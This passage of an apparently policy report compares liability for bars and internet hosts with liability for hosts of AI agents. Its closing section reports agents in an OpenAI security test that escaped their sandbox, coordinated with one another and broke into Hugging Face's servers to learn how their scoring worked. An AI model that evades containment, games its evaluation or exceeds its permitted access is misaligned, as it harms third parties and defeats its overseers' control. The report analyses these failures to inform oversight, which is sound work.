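A bar may face little financial risk from dram shop liability even in a state that has it. The victim may be unable to prove what staff saw, the legislature may have capped damages, or the bar may have a defence that depends more on its paperwork than on how it served the customer. The liability can also become so expensive to insure that careful bars close along with careless ones. Each of these failures violates at least one of the six conditions under which, in theory, such a rule should work.

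### Proving that a customer looked drunk

On November 29, 2018, Nasar Khan and a companion went to Cadot, a restaurant in Dallas. Their bar tab opened at 10:23 pm and closed at 10:30, with three vodka drinks and a sparkling wine on it. Khan drove his companion home, went inside for a while, and left shortly before midnight. Within ten minutes he hit the back of Barrie Myers's vehicle, which rolled several times. Myers was seriously hurt. A blood test at 3:06 am put Khan's alcohol level at 0.139%, above the legal limit of 0.08%.

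In *Raoger Corporation v. Barrie Myers*, decided by the Texas Supreme Court in April 2025, Myers lost without a trial because the court found no evidence of how Khan, a customer, had looked when the restaurant served him. Myers lost even though Khan testified that he had arrived sober and drunk nowhere else that night, and Myers's expert estimated that he must have had between ten and nineteen drinks.

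In Texas, a victim must show that when the customer was served, the seller could plainly see that the customer was drunk enough to be a clear danger. The Texas Supreme Court had adopted a "knew or should have known" test, which is easier for victims to meet, in its June 1987 El Chico decision, but the legislature replaced that test the same week.

Khan, his companion and the restaurant's owner all said Khan had seemed sober. The bartender did not remember the night. The police officer at the crash noticed nothing unusual until a sergeant smelled alcohol, and the first test to show signs of intoxication came at about 1 am. The judges reasoned that a blood test shows how much somebody drank but not how he looked while drinking it. Undisputed proof that Khan drank an outrageous amount at the bar would not have been enough by itself.

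The court described evidence that could be enough. An expert might testify that this customer, given his tolerance for alcohol, would have looked drunk at his blood alcohol level, and a witness might have seen him obviously drunk just after he left. The longer the time between leaving the bar and showing those signs, the weaker the inference. In an earlier Texas case that a victim won, several people had seen the customer stumble and slur his words in the bar, and one had offered to pay for his taxi.

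The result may have been right, since some people can drink heavily without looking drunk, but nobody can now tell whether Khan was one of them. If he was, the first condition failed, because there were no visible signs of danger before the harm. If he did look drunk, the third condition failed, because Myers could not trace the harm to the restaurant's conduct.

Drunk drivers who show few signs of intoxication are probably common. Naimi, Nelson and Brewer (2009), in *Driving After Binge Drinking*, surveyed people about their latest occasion of drinking five or more drinks. Of those who drank mostly in a bar, club or restaurant and then drove, nearly half had five or six drinks. That amount can put a person over the legal limit without making them stagger.

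New Mexico makes overservice easier to prove. According to Rammohan and colleagues, a blood alcohol level of 0.14% within 90 minutes of leaving a bar is presumptive evidence of overservice there, which counts as proof unless the bar can rebut it. The case then doesn't depend on witnesses remembering how the customer behaved, and the bar has a reason to count drinks as well as watch for slurred speech. But the presumption can also count against a bar that served a customer with a high tolerance who showed no signs of intoxication.

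It also depends on a quick blood test. Khan said he left the restaurant by about 11 pm, so police would have had to test his blood by 12:30. They tested it more than two and a half hours later, when his level was just under 0.14%. The body typically clears about 0.015 percentage points of alcohol an hour, so his level at midnight may have been about 0.18%, far above New Mexico's threshold.

### Caps, deadlines and immunity

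Even if a victim proves the case, a damages cap may limit recovery to part of the loss when the bar could pay all of it. The cap then defeats the purpose of the fourth condition, a defendant who can pay. Some caps apply only to non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering rather than medical bills or lost wages. *DC bill would cap liquor liability payouts at $500,000* (Santiago, 2026) reports on a proposal of this kind for the District of Columbia.

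If a crash caused a victim $800,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $2 million in non-economic damages, the proposed cap would reduce the most she could recover from $2.8 million to $1.3 million. The cap would cut a larger share of the damages for a child or a pensioner, because people with no wages to lose have mostly non-economic damages.

A cap that reduces what victims recover may not change how a bar serves. The bar in the earlier example, which stood to make $15 from a drunk customer, would still refuse to serve him if damages were capped at $500,000.

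Short deadlines for suing make the third condition harder to meet, because a victim needs time to find out where the driver had been drinking. Myers did not add the restaurant to his lawsuit until March 2020, fifteen months after the crash. Under a one-year deadline, his claim against the restaurant would have failed before anyone considered whether Khan had looked drunk.

An immunity statute removes the liability. In 1971 the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Vesely v. Sager* that a seller could be liable for serving a drunk customer who then injured someone. In 1978 the legislature overturned that ruling and two later ones by declaring that drinking alcohol, not serving it, is the legal cause of the injury. It left an exception for sellers who serve obviously drunk minors. Serving an obviously drunk adult is still a crime in California, but the people he injures cannot sue the bar.

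Nobody has established whether these limits led to more deaths. The panel studies cannot compare California before and after its statute, because their data begin in 1982 or later. Federal records of fatal crashes begin in 1975, which leaves only three years of data before the change.

### The Texas training defence

Texas gives bars a safe harbour if they train their staff. Under the 1987 law, an employee's illegal sale does not count as the employer's if three things are true:

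1. The employer requires its employees to attend a training course approved by the state's alcohol regulator.
2. The employee who made the sale attended such a course.
3. The employer did not directly or indirectly encourage the employee to break the law.

The state's highest court first interpreted this defence in a case about a pool hall's opening night in 1999. John Parker said staff gave him 10 to 15 free drinks, including two from the manager. He argued with another customer, who punched him in the parking lot. Parker fell, hit his head on the pavement and, he alleged, suffered a disabling brain injury.

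In *20801, Inc. v. John L. Parker* (2008), Chief Justice Jefferson divided the burden of proof. The bar has to prove the first two points, which it can do with training records. The victim has to prove that the bar encouraged overservice, because a bar could hardly prove that it had never done so in any way. The bar does not have to show that it enforced its rules on the night in question. The court reasoned that a bar needs the defence only when a trained employee has broken the rules, so requiring this proof would make the defence useless.

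The ruling also helped victims, because the court held that careless encouragement is enough and rejected the bar's argument that it must be deliberate. A bar might encourage overservice by failing to punish it, by setting sales quotas too high, or by having an owner who serves drunk customers himself. If a senior manager makes the illegal sale, the defence may not apply at all. The court sent Parker's case back so that he could look for evidence of this kind.

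Such evidence is hard to find. In *Watson v. Shooters Billiards & Sports Bar, LLC* (Texas Court of Appeals, 2025), a woman drank at a restaurant and then at a sports bar in Austin. At about 2:20 am, her car crossed into oncoming traffic and killed a passenger in another car. Her blood alcohol was 0.245%. The sports bar produced training certificates for everyone who served alcohol there, which settled the first two points.

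The victim's family then had to prove that the bar had encouraged its staff to serve drunk people. They produced a list of complaints to the alcohol regulator, evidence that an employee had bought eight drinks with a staff discount, and testimony that a server accused of flirting with a customer to sell him drinks was still working there two weeks later. The court held that none of this showed encouragement. For example, the records did not include the outcomes of the complaints, so the family could not use them to show that the bar had left violations unpunished. Because the defence succeeded, the court never decided whether the woman had looked drunk when the bar served her.

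The defence therefore gives bars more reason to certify staff than to serve carefully. The bar in the earlier example faces an expected cost of $100 if it serves a drunk customer. If certified staff make the sale and a victim could prove encouragement in only one case in ten, that cost falls to $10, less than the $15 profit. The owner still cannot safely tell servers to keep pouring, but he gains little by adding staff on busy nights or watching more closely whom they serve.

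The defence weakens deterrence and increases training, but training rarely increased refusals in the trials. A better defence would depend on results, such as how often staff refused to serve actors sent to test them. The same problem would arise if compute providers could escape liability with a safety certificate that did not depend on how they handled complaints.

### Compulsory insurance in South Carolina

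In 2017 South Carolina's legislature tried to make sure that bars could pay damages by requiring businesses that serve alcohol after 5 pm to carry at least $1 million of liquor liability insurance. Insurance Journal's *South Carolina Bars, Eateries Closing Down for Lack of Affordable Liability Coverage* (2023) traces the requirement to a crash in which a drunk driver killed two people and severely injured a police officer. Neither the driver nor the bar had liability insurance, and the county that employed the officer paid the medical expenses.

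The law formally addressed the fourth condition, but it worked only if insurers offered coverage that bars could afford. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that one restaurateur told legislators his yearly premium had risen from $62,000 to more than $115,000. The head of the state's restaurant association cited premiums as high as $350,000 for a relatively small bistro. These figures are probably not typical, and they come from people who wanted the law changed.

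Yet insurers lost about $1.77 for every dollar of premium they earned from 2017 to 2022, according to the South Carolina Department of Insurance's *Status Report on the South Carolina Commercial Liability Insurance Market* (2024). Annual losses ranged from $0.91 to about $2.60 per dollar of premium. Over the six years, premiums covered only about 36% of claims and expenses, so bars as a group paid much less than their cover cost insurers. The figures come from the insurers and include estimates for unsettled claims, but modest errors in those estimates would not explain so large a shortfall.

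The department's data show that South Carolina's average claim had recently been about the same size as in surrounding states, but that the state had considerably more claims for each million dollars of premium. So the common explanation that juries award too much doesn't fit well as the reason South Carolina did worse than its neighbors. The economist Hartwig gives a version of that explanation in Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance magazine, where he blames lawyers who target alcohol cases and win "ever-larger jury verdicts and settlements". The higher ratio of claims to premium could mean that bars caused more harm, that victims sued more readily, or that premiums were too low, since charging less for the same risk raises the ratio.

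The department's count of insurance groups in the market rose from 45 to 48 in 2019 and then stayed about level through 2022, although business owners said that insurers had left the state. Some insurers may have left after 2022, or stayed but turned away new customers. Several well-known bars and concert venues closed, and their owners blamed premiums. Press reports give no total for the closures, and the pandemic also closed bars during these years.

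### Joint and several liability

Joint and several liability makes it harder for an insurer to predict what a bar will owe. Suppose a jury awards $2 million and finds the driver 90% at fault and the bar 10%, and the driver can pay only $25,000. If each party pays only its own share, the bar owes $200,000 and the victim goes without nearly $1.8 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the remaining $1,975,000 from the bar, or as much of it as the bar's insurance and assets will cover.

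Victims have a strong case that someone else should bear the losses a drunk driver cannot pay. When state senators debated suspending the insurance requirement in 2026, Ronnie Sabb, a senator and injury lawyer, objected that victims of uninsured bars could get nothing. Another injury lawyer, Trey Harrell, argues in FITSNews' *South Carolina Needs Fewer Wrecks, Not Fewer Rights* (2026) that the state should prevent crashes instead of limiting lawsuits, since its rate of drunk-driving deaths was the highest in the country in 2024. Both lawyers earn their living from such claims, but the police officer's case shows that the problem is real.

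The venues' best argument is that careful bars pay for careless ones. Shane Massey, South Carolina's Senate majority leader, said that in trying to catch the bad bars, the legislature had "more severely punished the good ones". Claims Journal's *Can Captive’s Hands-On Vetting of Bars Provide Answer to SC Liquor Liability* (2026) reports that the president of the state's insurance agents' association said many bars had tightened ID checks, shortened their hours and trained their servers but still could not find reasonably priced insurance.

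The economic case for liability implies that a bar should close if it cannot earn enough to pay for the harm it causes, so the closures alone do not prove that the policy failed. It failed because insurers could not tell which bars caused little harm, and bars of that kind closed as a result. Those bars are like lawful customers whom a cautious host turns away, so the sixth condition, that mistakes do little harm, was not met either.

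### The 2025 reform

South Carolina changed the law in May 2025, effective January 2026. COLAtoday's *What South Carolina’s new liquor liability law means for local businesses* notes that the reform altered how parties share liability, though the agents' association still complained in 2026 that joint and several liability continued. The reform kept the $1 million insurance requirement but let bars reduce it by taking precautions. For example, closing before midnight lowered the minimum by $250,000, and keeping alcohol below 40% of sales lowered it by $100,000. The reform also required servers to take training.

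The first results were poor. States Newsroom's *SC senators vote to suspend law requiring alcohol insurance for bars, restaurants* (2026) reports Massey saying that no insurer was selling the smaller policies. Another senator, who was opening a bourbon bar, qualified for a reduction but found that insurers would sell him only a $1 million policy. Massey also told a newspaper, quoted in Insurance Journal's *South Carolina Senate Votes to Suspend $1M Liquor Liability Insurance Requirement* (2026), that premiums for many businesses kept rising.

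Even if insurers had offered policies with lower limits, the savings might have been slight. If an insurer faced nine claims for $200,000 and one for $1 million, it would pay $2.8 million in total. Lowering the limit from $1 million to $900,000 would save it $100,000, or less than 4%, because the limit affects only the largest claim. Earlier closing could reduce the number of claims, but insurers would want evidence of that before cutting their prices.

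In April 2026 the Senate voted to suspend the requirement for a year. A budget committee rejected the suspension because it would have changed permanent law, as the chairman of the House budget committee explained in InsuranceNewsNet's *South Carolina budget committee rejects proposal to relax bar insurance mandate*. Judgments of the reform therefore rest on a few months' experience and the word of politicians who wanted to go further. The regulator's newer request for insurers' data, described in Insurance Journal's *Data Call* (2025), covers 2015 to 2024, so it cannot show the reform's effects.

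A more promising response came from the bar owners. Ragnar Hospitality Insurance is a captive, an insurer set up to cover its own members, and the state authorized the arrangement in 2025. Its founder, Andrew Reina, says in Claims Journal that most insurers look only at alcohol sales. His staff make unannounced visits, ask rival bar owners about an applicant, and check whether the bathrooms are clean. He turned down one bar after hearing a customer order ten jello shots at a dollar each.

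By July 2026 Ragnar had signed up 39 establishments. It offered one of them cover for $23,000 a year, compared with $42,000 from the cheapest conventional insurer. In theory, this kind of pricing preserves deterrence. But an insurer can easily offer low premiums before claims arrive, and one insurance agent doubted that such close inspection could last. If Ragnar takes the safest bars, conventional insurers will also be left with a riskier group and may raise their prices again.

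### Where refused customers go

A refusal prevents less harm if the customer then drinks somewhere else. Rammohan and colleagues considered whether enforcement might push drunk customers and under-age drinkers into less supervised places, and found no evidence either way. The later New Mexico survey could not settle the question because it did not follow individual drinkers.

Data on where people drink give an indirect answer, but the most quoted figures need correcting. Rammohan and colleagues write that bars, clubs and restaurants accounted for 54.3% of binge drinking episodes and homes for 35.7%. In the survey they cite, by Naimi and colleagues, those percentages cover only binges after which the drinker drove. Most binges overall took place in homes. The survey covered 14,085 binge drinkers in 18 states in 2003 and 2004 and asked whether they had driven during their latest binge or within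 about two hours of it.

| Where they drank most | Share of binges | Share of those binges followed by driving | Share of all driving after binges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own home | 38.3% | 4.0% | 12.8% |
| Another person's home | 20.0% | 13.6% | 22.9% |
| Restaurant | 7.4% | 16.3% | 10.1% |
| Bar or club | 25.3% | 20.8% | 44.2% |
| Elsewhere | 9.0% | 13.2% | 10.0% |

These figures suggest that displacement does not always cancel the benefit of refusal. Of 1,000 binges in bars, about 208 would be followed by driving. If all 1,000 moved to the drinkers' own homes, and the drinkers behaved like other people who drink at home, the number would fall to 40. On the same assumption, it would be 136 if they moved to friends' homes and still 208 if they moved to other bars. The fifth condition is therefore less strict for alcohol than it first appears, at least for road deaths. An AI agent that moves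 to another host is more like the customer who finds another bar, because the new host gives it the same ability to do harm.

The calculation probably understates the risk that a customer whom a bar refuses late in the evening will drive drunk. People who drink at home usually have no reason to drive afterwards, but he is already out and may have a car parked nearby. If he drives to a friend's house for another drink, he drives drunk on the way there. The figures are more relevant to customers who hear that a bar has become strict and decide to drink at home next time. Drinking at home can also lead to violence there, which road statistics do not record.

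When a bar closes, as some did in South Carolina, its customers may drink at home or travel to another bar. Those who travel may have a longer drive home, so closing a careful bar could make the roads more dangerous. Nobody appears to have measured which effect was larger.

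## How internet hosts behaved under liability, immunity and abuse reports

Internet hosts resemble the firms that run AI agents much more than bars do, and many rent out the same servers. They rarely meet their customers, usually learn of trouble from a complaint, and can cut off a customer quickly. US law has treated them differently depending on what the customer did. They have risked huge damages for their customers' copyright infringement, while Section 230, a 1996 statute, has protected them from most other claims over what users post. In 2018 Congress removed part of that protection for sex trafficking. When a customer's website spreads malware, hosts mostly act voluntarily.

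These differences are the nearest thing to direct evidence on venue-style liability. Unlike the bar studies, which often counted deaths, the studies of hosts mostly count notices, removals and repairs, so they are better evidence of hosts' conduct than of harm.

### Notice and takedown

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives hosts a safe harbour from liability for their users' copyright infringement. A host that stores users' files qualifies by following a procedure called notice and takedown:

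1. A copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and says where the unlawful copy is.
2. The host promptly removes the copy or blocks access to it.
3. The user may dispute the claim in a counter-notice. The host can then restore the material after a ten-day wait.

The host must also have a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. It does not have to search for infringement, but it can lose its protection if it knows of an unlawful copy, or of facts that make the infringement apparent, and leaves the copy up. This resembles the "should have known" test in dram shop law, except that courts require knowledge of specific infringements, not just a general awareness that many users are pirates.

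The penalties favor removal. A copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, without proving any loss. Someone who sends a false notice owes only the damages the other side can prove. A user would find it hard to win anything from a host that removed a lawful file.

### How many notices were doubtful

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) give the most detailed account of the system in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and senders of notices. They also checked by hand a random sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests made over six months, mostly to Google's web search.

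Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. About 4% targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work, which implies about 4.5 million such requests in the full set. Another 15% may not have identified the work or the copy clearly enough. About 7% raised a question of fair use, the US rule that allows some uses of a work without permission.

Requests to Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses, were worse, with about 70% raising serious questions about their validity. One person sent 53% of all the image search requests, and hers were probably all invalid. Without her, the doubtful share would have been about 36%. A company that hosts AI agents could likewise receive many invalid complaints from one determined person.

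A request counted as questionable could still be valid. Some of the vague requests probably concerned real infringements, and copyright owners would have won on some of the fair use questions. Requests to a search engine may also differ from those sent to a company that rents out servers. Google helped fund the research and has an interest in the subject, though Urban and colleagues state that no funder directed their work or reviewed the results before publication.

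### Hosts that removed material when in doubt

Most of the hosts that Urban and colleagues interviewed removed material when they were unsure about a claim. Four said they removed everything they were asked to. One with a careful review board described each decision to reject a notice as "betting the company". Another said its staff would make six attempts to find the material identified in a notice, although 7% to 8% of the requests it received concerned material that was not on its servers.

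This is the excessive refusal that Hamdani predicted for hosts that lose nothing by removing a customer's material. His theory also fits the exceptions. Hosts that depended on a loyal community were more willing to question a notice, because wrongful removals could drive their users to a competitor. One of them would ask the sender to withdraw a notice that seemed to target fair use, but it removed the material if the sender insisted.

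Counter-notices did little to correct mistaken takedowns. Hosts described the procedure as impractical, and Urban and colleagues found no use of it in either of their samples. Lawful material sometimes came back because a host contacted the copyright owner, or because the user complained on social media and the owner wanted to avoid bad publicity.

Most hosts still had people review each notice, but those that received hundreds of thousands or millions of notices had automated the work. Some of these went further than the law required by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly. Smaller hosts worried that they could not afford such systems if courts came to expect them or they became customary.

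### Cox and its repeat infringers

An internet access provider does not store its subscribers' files, so it cannot take them down and can only cut off the connection. The long dispute between Cox Communications, a US provider, and the major record labels therefore closely resembles the case of a bar that keeps serving drunk customers.

In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite warnings and could end with termination. Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in those two years, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026).

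An appeals court held that Cox had lost the safe harbour because it had not reasonably carried out a policy of terminating repeat infringers. A jury then found Cox liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded just under $100,000 for each, or $1 billion in total. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement. It thought the jury could conclude that Cox had kept known infringers connected to avoid losing revenue.

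Cox hardly ever refused service, while hosts facing the same copyright damages removed files even when the infringement was doubtful. The most likely reason is that a host loses almost nothing by deleting a file. An internet provider that terminates a subscriber loses the monthly fee and also cuts off everyone else in the household, most of whom may have done nothing wrong.

### What the Supreme Court decided

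On March 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a copyright owner can now prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. A service with substantial lawful uses, such as an internet connection, is not tailored to infringement.

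A provider is therefore not liable merely because it keeps serving a customer it knows is infringing copyright. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but would have left room for claims that a provider aided and abetted an infringer. They also thought that, under the ruling, internet providers faced no realistic prospect of liability, whatever they knew about their users.

The majority relied partly on a 1911 decision, according to which a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans does not make the seller responsible. The passage, which Ochoa quotes at greater length, concerns a seller of "spirituous liquor". Under dram shop law, by contrast, a seller can be responsible for serving a visibly drunk buyer.

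Ochoa objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. A company that sold video recorders could not know which buyers would copy films illegally, and it had no further dealings with them. Cox had a continuing relationship with each subscriber and could cut off service once it learned of the infringement. This is a good reason to think a provider can prevent more harm than a manufacturer. But the majority reasoned that Congress usually creates this kind of liability expressly, and it declined to extend the liability beyond the Court's precedents without weighing who was best placed to prevent harm.

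The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to also make it harder to sue AI companies over their users' infringement. The decision concerns copyright, however, so it does not settle what a host owes a patient whose records a customer's agent has published. It also leaves legislatures free to write a stricter rule.

### A test of what liability was doing

The decision quickly ended most of the pressure on internet providers. PYMNTS's *Tech Vs. Copyright Script Gets a Rewrite* (2026) reported in April that the three biggest record companies had dropped their suits against Verizon and Altice. The provider RCN has asked a court to dismiss what it calls the major labels' last such suit, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

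Lawyers disagree about what providers will do now. Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* notes that Cox's lawyer agreed in court that the safe harbour would no longer "do anything at all" if Cox won. But Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, expects no material change in how platforms enforce copyright. She thinks a platform's response to notices still matters to the Court.

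Researchers could settle this by counting the warnings and terminations that providers issued before and after March 2026. If providers issued them out of fear of liability, both numbers should fall. Nobody appears to have published such a count. It would also be useful evidence about AI hosts, because courts seldom remove a liability rule from a whole industry in one day.

### Websites that carried sex advertisements

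The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, became law on April 11, 2018. It narrowed Section 230's protection and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or if the operator recklessly disregards that it contributes to sex trafficking. People injured by these aggravated offences can sue for damages.

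Sites reacted before anyone had tested the law in court. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its entire personals section in March 2018, after Congress had passed the bill but before it took effect. The closure removed ads from people who were only looking for a date. Texas bars also seem to have become more careful years before a court held that they could be liable, but their early reaction did not obviously harm anyone.

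Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest website for buying and selling sex, five days before FOSTA became law, so the seizure could have caused much of what happened next. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the two events. Craigslist's closure of its personals section is clearer evidence about the law because it came before the seizure.

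Prosecutors made little use of FOSTA. By March 2021 the Justice Department had brought one case for an aggravated offence under the law, against the owner of the website cityxguide.com, and had not sought compensation for victims. One person had sued for damages under the same part of the law, but a court dismissed the case. Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that prosecutors already had success with racketeering and money-laundering charges. Between 2014 and 2020, prosecutors brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such sites, mostly without FOSTA.

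### Where the buyers and sellers went

Buyers and sellers moved each time a leading site closed to them. In 2010 Craigslist removed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and Backpage became the market leader. When Backpage closed in 2018, the market split among many sites, including "sugar dating" sites that offer paid relationships and boards where buyers review sellers. Several sites shut down or suspended their US operations, and others moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, mainly to Europe.

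Investigations became harder after Backpage closed. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, and the police knew how it worked. Sites abroad may not answer voluntarily, and formal requests through foreign governments can take months or years. In a 2019 document cited by GAO, the FBI reported that it had become significantly less able to find victims and traffickers after the closure.

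The closures may have reduced trafficking despite the displacement. The remaining advertising sites had more spam and scams than Backpage, so some traffickers may have found fewer buyers. GAO did not measure how much trafficking took place. Federal trafficking cases had been falling since 2015, but largely because the Justice Department was bringing fewer of them, so the number of cases is not a reliable measure of trafficking.

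FOSTA harmed people it was not meant to punish. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that the law probably put sex workers in more danger, because some lost the websites they used to advertise and communicate and had to work on the street. FOSTA therefore seems to have done badly on two of the six conditions for success, little displacement and little harm from mistakes. It is uncertain how badly it did, because the seizure of Backpage would have had some of the same effects.

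### Reports of malware

Criminals often break into ordinary websites and use them to infect visitors' computers, and the owners may not know. Volunteers and security firms look for infected sites and report them to the owners and hosts, who decide for themselves whether to act. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, a survey of research on this system, describes it as voluntary.

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) tested whether abuse reports get infected sites cleaned up faster. Over two months in 2011, they took infected sites that people had reported to StopBadware, an anti-malware organization, and sent detailed notices about some, minimal notices about others, and none about the rest.

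| Share of infected sites clean after | Detailed notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 32% | 13% |
| 16 days | 62% | 45% |

Nearly all the benefit of a detailed notice came on the first day. The share of sites cleaned was 19 percentage points higher with a detailed notice than without one after one day, and 17 points higher after sixteen. Of the sites still infected after the first day, 44% of those with a detailed notice were clean by day 16, compared with 37% of those without one. People who acted on the notice seem to have done so right away.

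Notices with minimal detail worked about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another source did not help. A well-known sender does not seem to get better results than an unknown one. So the most important quality of a complaint is enough detail for somebody to find and fix the problem. Copyright notices had the same weakness. Hosts told Urban and colleagues that the most common defect was failing to say exactly where the material was. A venue-style rule could therefore treat a complaint as a warning sign only if it contains enough detail for the host to check.

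More than a third of the sites were still infected 16 days after a detailed notice. More hosts might have acted if they had faced liability, but the experiment did not test that.

The owners of these sites were also victims, and most presumably wanted the malware gone, so the results are a better guide to an agent that acts against its operator's wishes than to one whose operator is a thief. In the clinic example, a detailed complaint on Tuesday might have stopped the agent if somebody at the rental company had read it.

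### Hosts that sell to criminals

Some hosts attract customers by promising to ignore complaints. Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian company, once advertised "DMCA Ignored" hosting. The television company DISH sued it in a US court in 2024, alleging that it had ignored more than 500 notices about pirate broadcasts, and won a $41.85 million default judgment in November 2025. Virtual Systems later argued that the Cox ruling undermined the judgment, but the judge refused to throw it out. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that the company's website still welcomes pirate-friendly business and describes Ukraine as "much more tolerant to copyright breaches".

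A large judgment has little effect on a host that stays beyond the reach of the court that issued it. Copyright owners similarly told Urban and colleagues that they were frustrated by foreign sites that ignored their notices.

Criminals may also be using the servers of respectable hosts without those hosts knowing. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) showed this using databases that police had seized from MaxiDed, a host that catered to criminals. MaxiDed was largely a marketplace for servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies. Closing one supplier would have made little difference because there were so many others. But profit margins were very thin, so a small increase in costs might have made the business unsustainable. Liability could raise those costs if it led legitimate hosts to check their resellers more carefully.

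Disconnecting a criminal host can reduce harm temporarily. In November 2008, two network companies cut off McColo, a California host whose machines controlled several of the largest networks of hijacked computers used to send spam. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight. By the following March, spam had returned to about its earlier level, according to Google's measurements.

If the recovery was steady, those four months had about a third less spam than usual, or roughly six weeks' worth. Disconnecting one company had a substantial but temporary benefit. The network companies acted on evidence that a journalist and security researchers had collected, without a court order.

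### Why hosts responded so differently

| Case | Main pressure to act | Cost to the host of acting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and links covered by the DMCA | Very high damages | Very low | Removed most material on request, including some that was probably lawful |
| Cox's repeat infringers | Very high damages | The subscriber's fees | Terminated 32 accounts in two years |
| Craigslist's personals section in 2018 | Possible criminal charges | One section of the site | Closed the whole section |
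| Hacked websites | A complaint | Some staff time | Cleaned up more sites if the complaint was detailed |
| Virtual Systems | A foreign judgment | Customers it had advertised for | Went on courting them |

The burden of acting on a complaint explains this pattern better than liability alone. Cox ignored many thousands of notices despite the risk of enormous damages, while some hosts and website owners cleaned up malware after a single notice that carried no threat. Hosts acted readily when the burden was small and the complaint specified what to look for. They removed too much when a wrongful removal had almost no consequences for them but wrongly leaving material up might ruin them.

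Whether abuse moved to another host depended more on the customer. The owner of a hacked website has no reason to take the malware elsewhere, but a spammer or trafficker has reason to move. Spammers and traffickers found a new host each time, although the move could take months and the new host might be more expensive or less reliable.

This explanation rests on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways, and nobody assigned liability to hosts at random. Cox, for example, may have thought a lawsuit was unlikely, rather than judging that its subscribers' fees were worth the risk. But if what a host loses by acting does matter this much, a compute provider's response to liability will depend partly on its technology. A provider that can pause one suspicious program is in much the same position as a website deleting a file, while one that can only close the customer's whole account has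 the same reason to hesitate as Cox did.

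## AI agent incidents and what the host could see

Making hosts liable for ignoring signs of danger can work only if they can see those signs. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of what hosts of AI agents could see and what they did about it. Individual incidents can establish that something happens, but not how often. For each incident, it matters who hosted the agent, which signs appeared, who noticed them and when, and whether refusing service would have prevented the harm.

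The most detailed accounts are of developers testing their own agents. This is a drawback, because venue-style liability would mostly apply to agents that customers run on someone else's machines.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another.

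METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unknowingly given many of them impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, although they recognized that the attack was outside their task.

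The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The report also lists the dates of the earlier warnings.

| Date | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not put a stop to it |
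| June 27 | A security tool reported suspicious scanning, which staff traced to a hacking test | Let the test continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Shut the service down, cancelled the agents' credentials, repaired the known flaws and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face | Nothing |
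| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and stopped the tests |

On July 20, a week after the break-in had ended, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that by then Hugging Face had already contained the attack and the FBI knew about it. On July 17, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI had contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI made the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its agents had taken, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack.

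### Warnings that looked normal

If OpenAI had not resumed testing on July 7, this attack would not have happened, because the agents that carried it out started running on or after that date. Stopping the test on June 27 might not have been enough, since OpenAI could have started another one a week later without understanding the problem.

On July 5, OpenAI responded much as a careful host might after a complaint. It found the fault, removed the agents' access and repaired the system. But the agents found another way onto the internet the day after testing resumed. Under a rule that required the host only to respond to the warning, OpenAI would have done little wrong.

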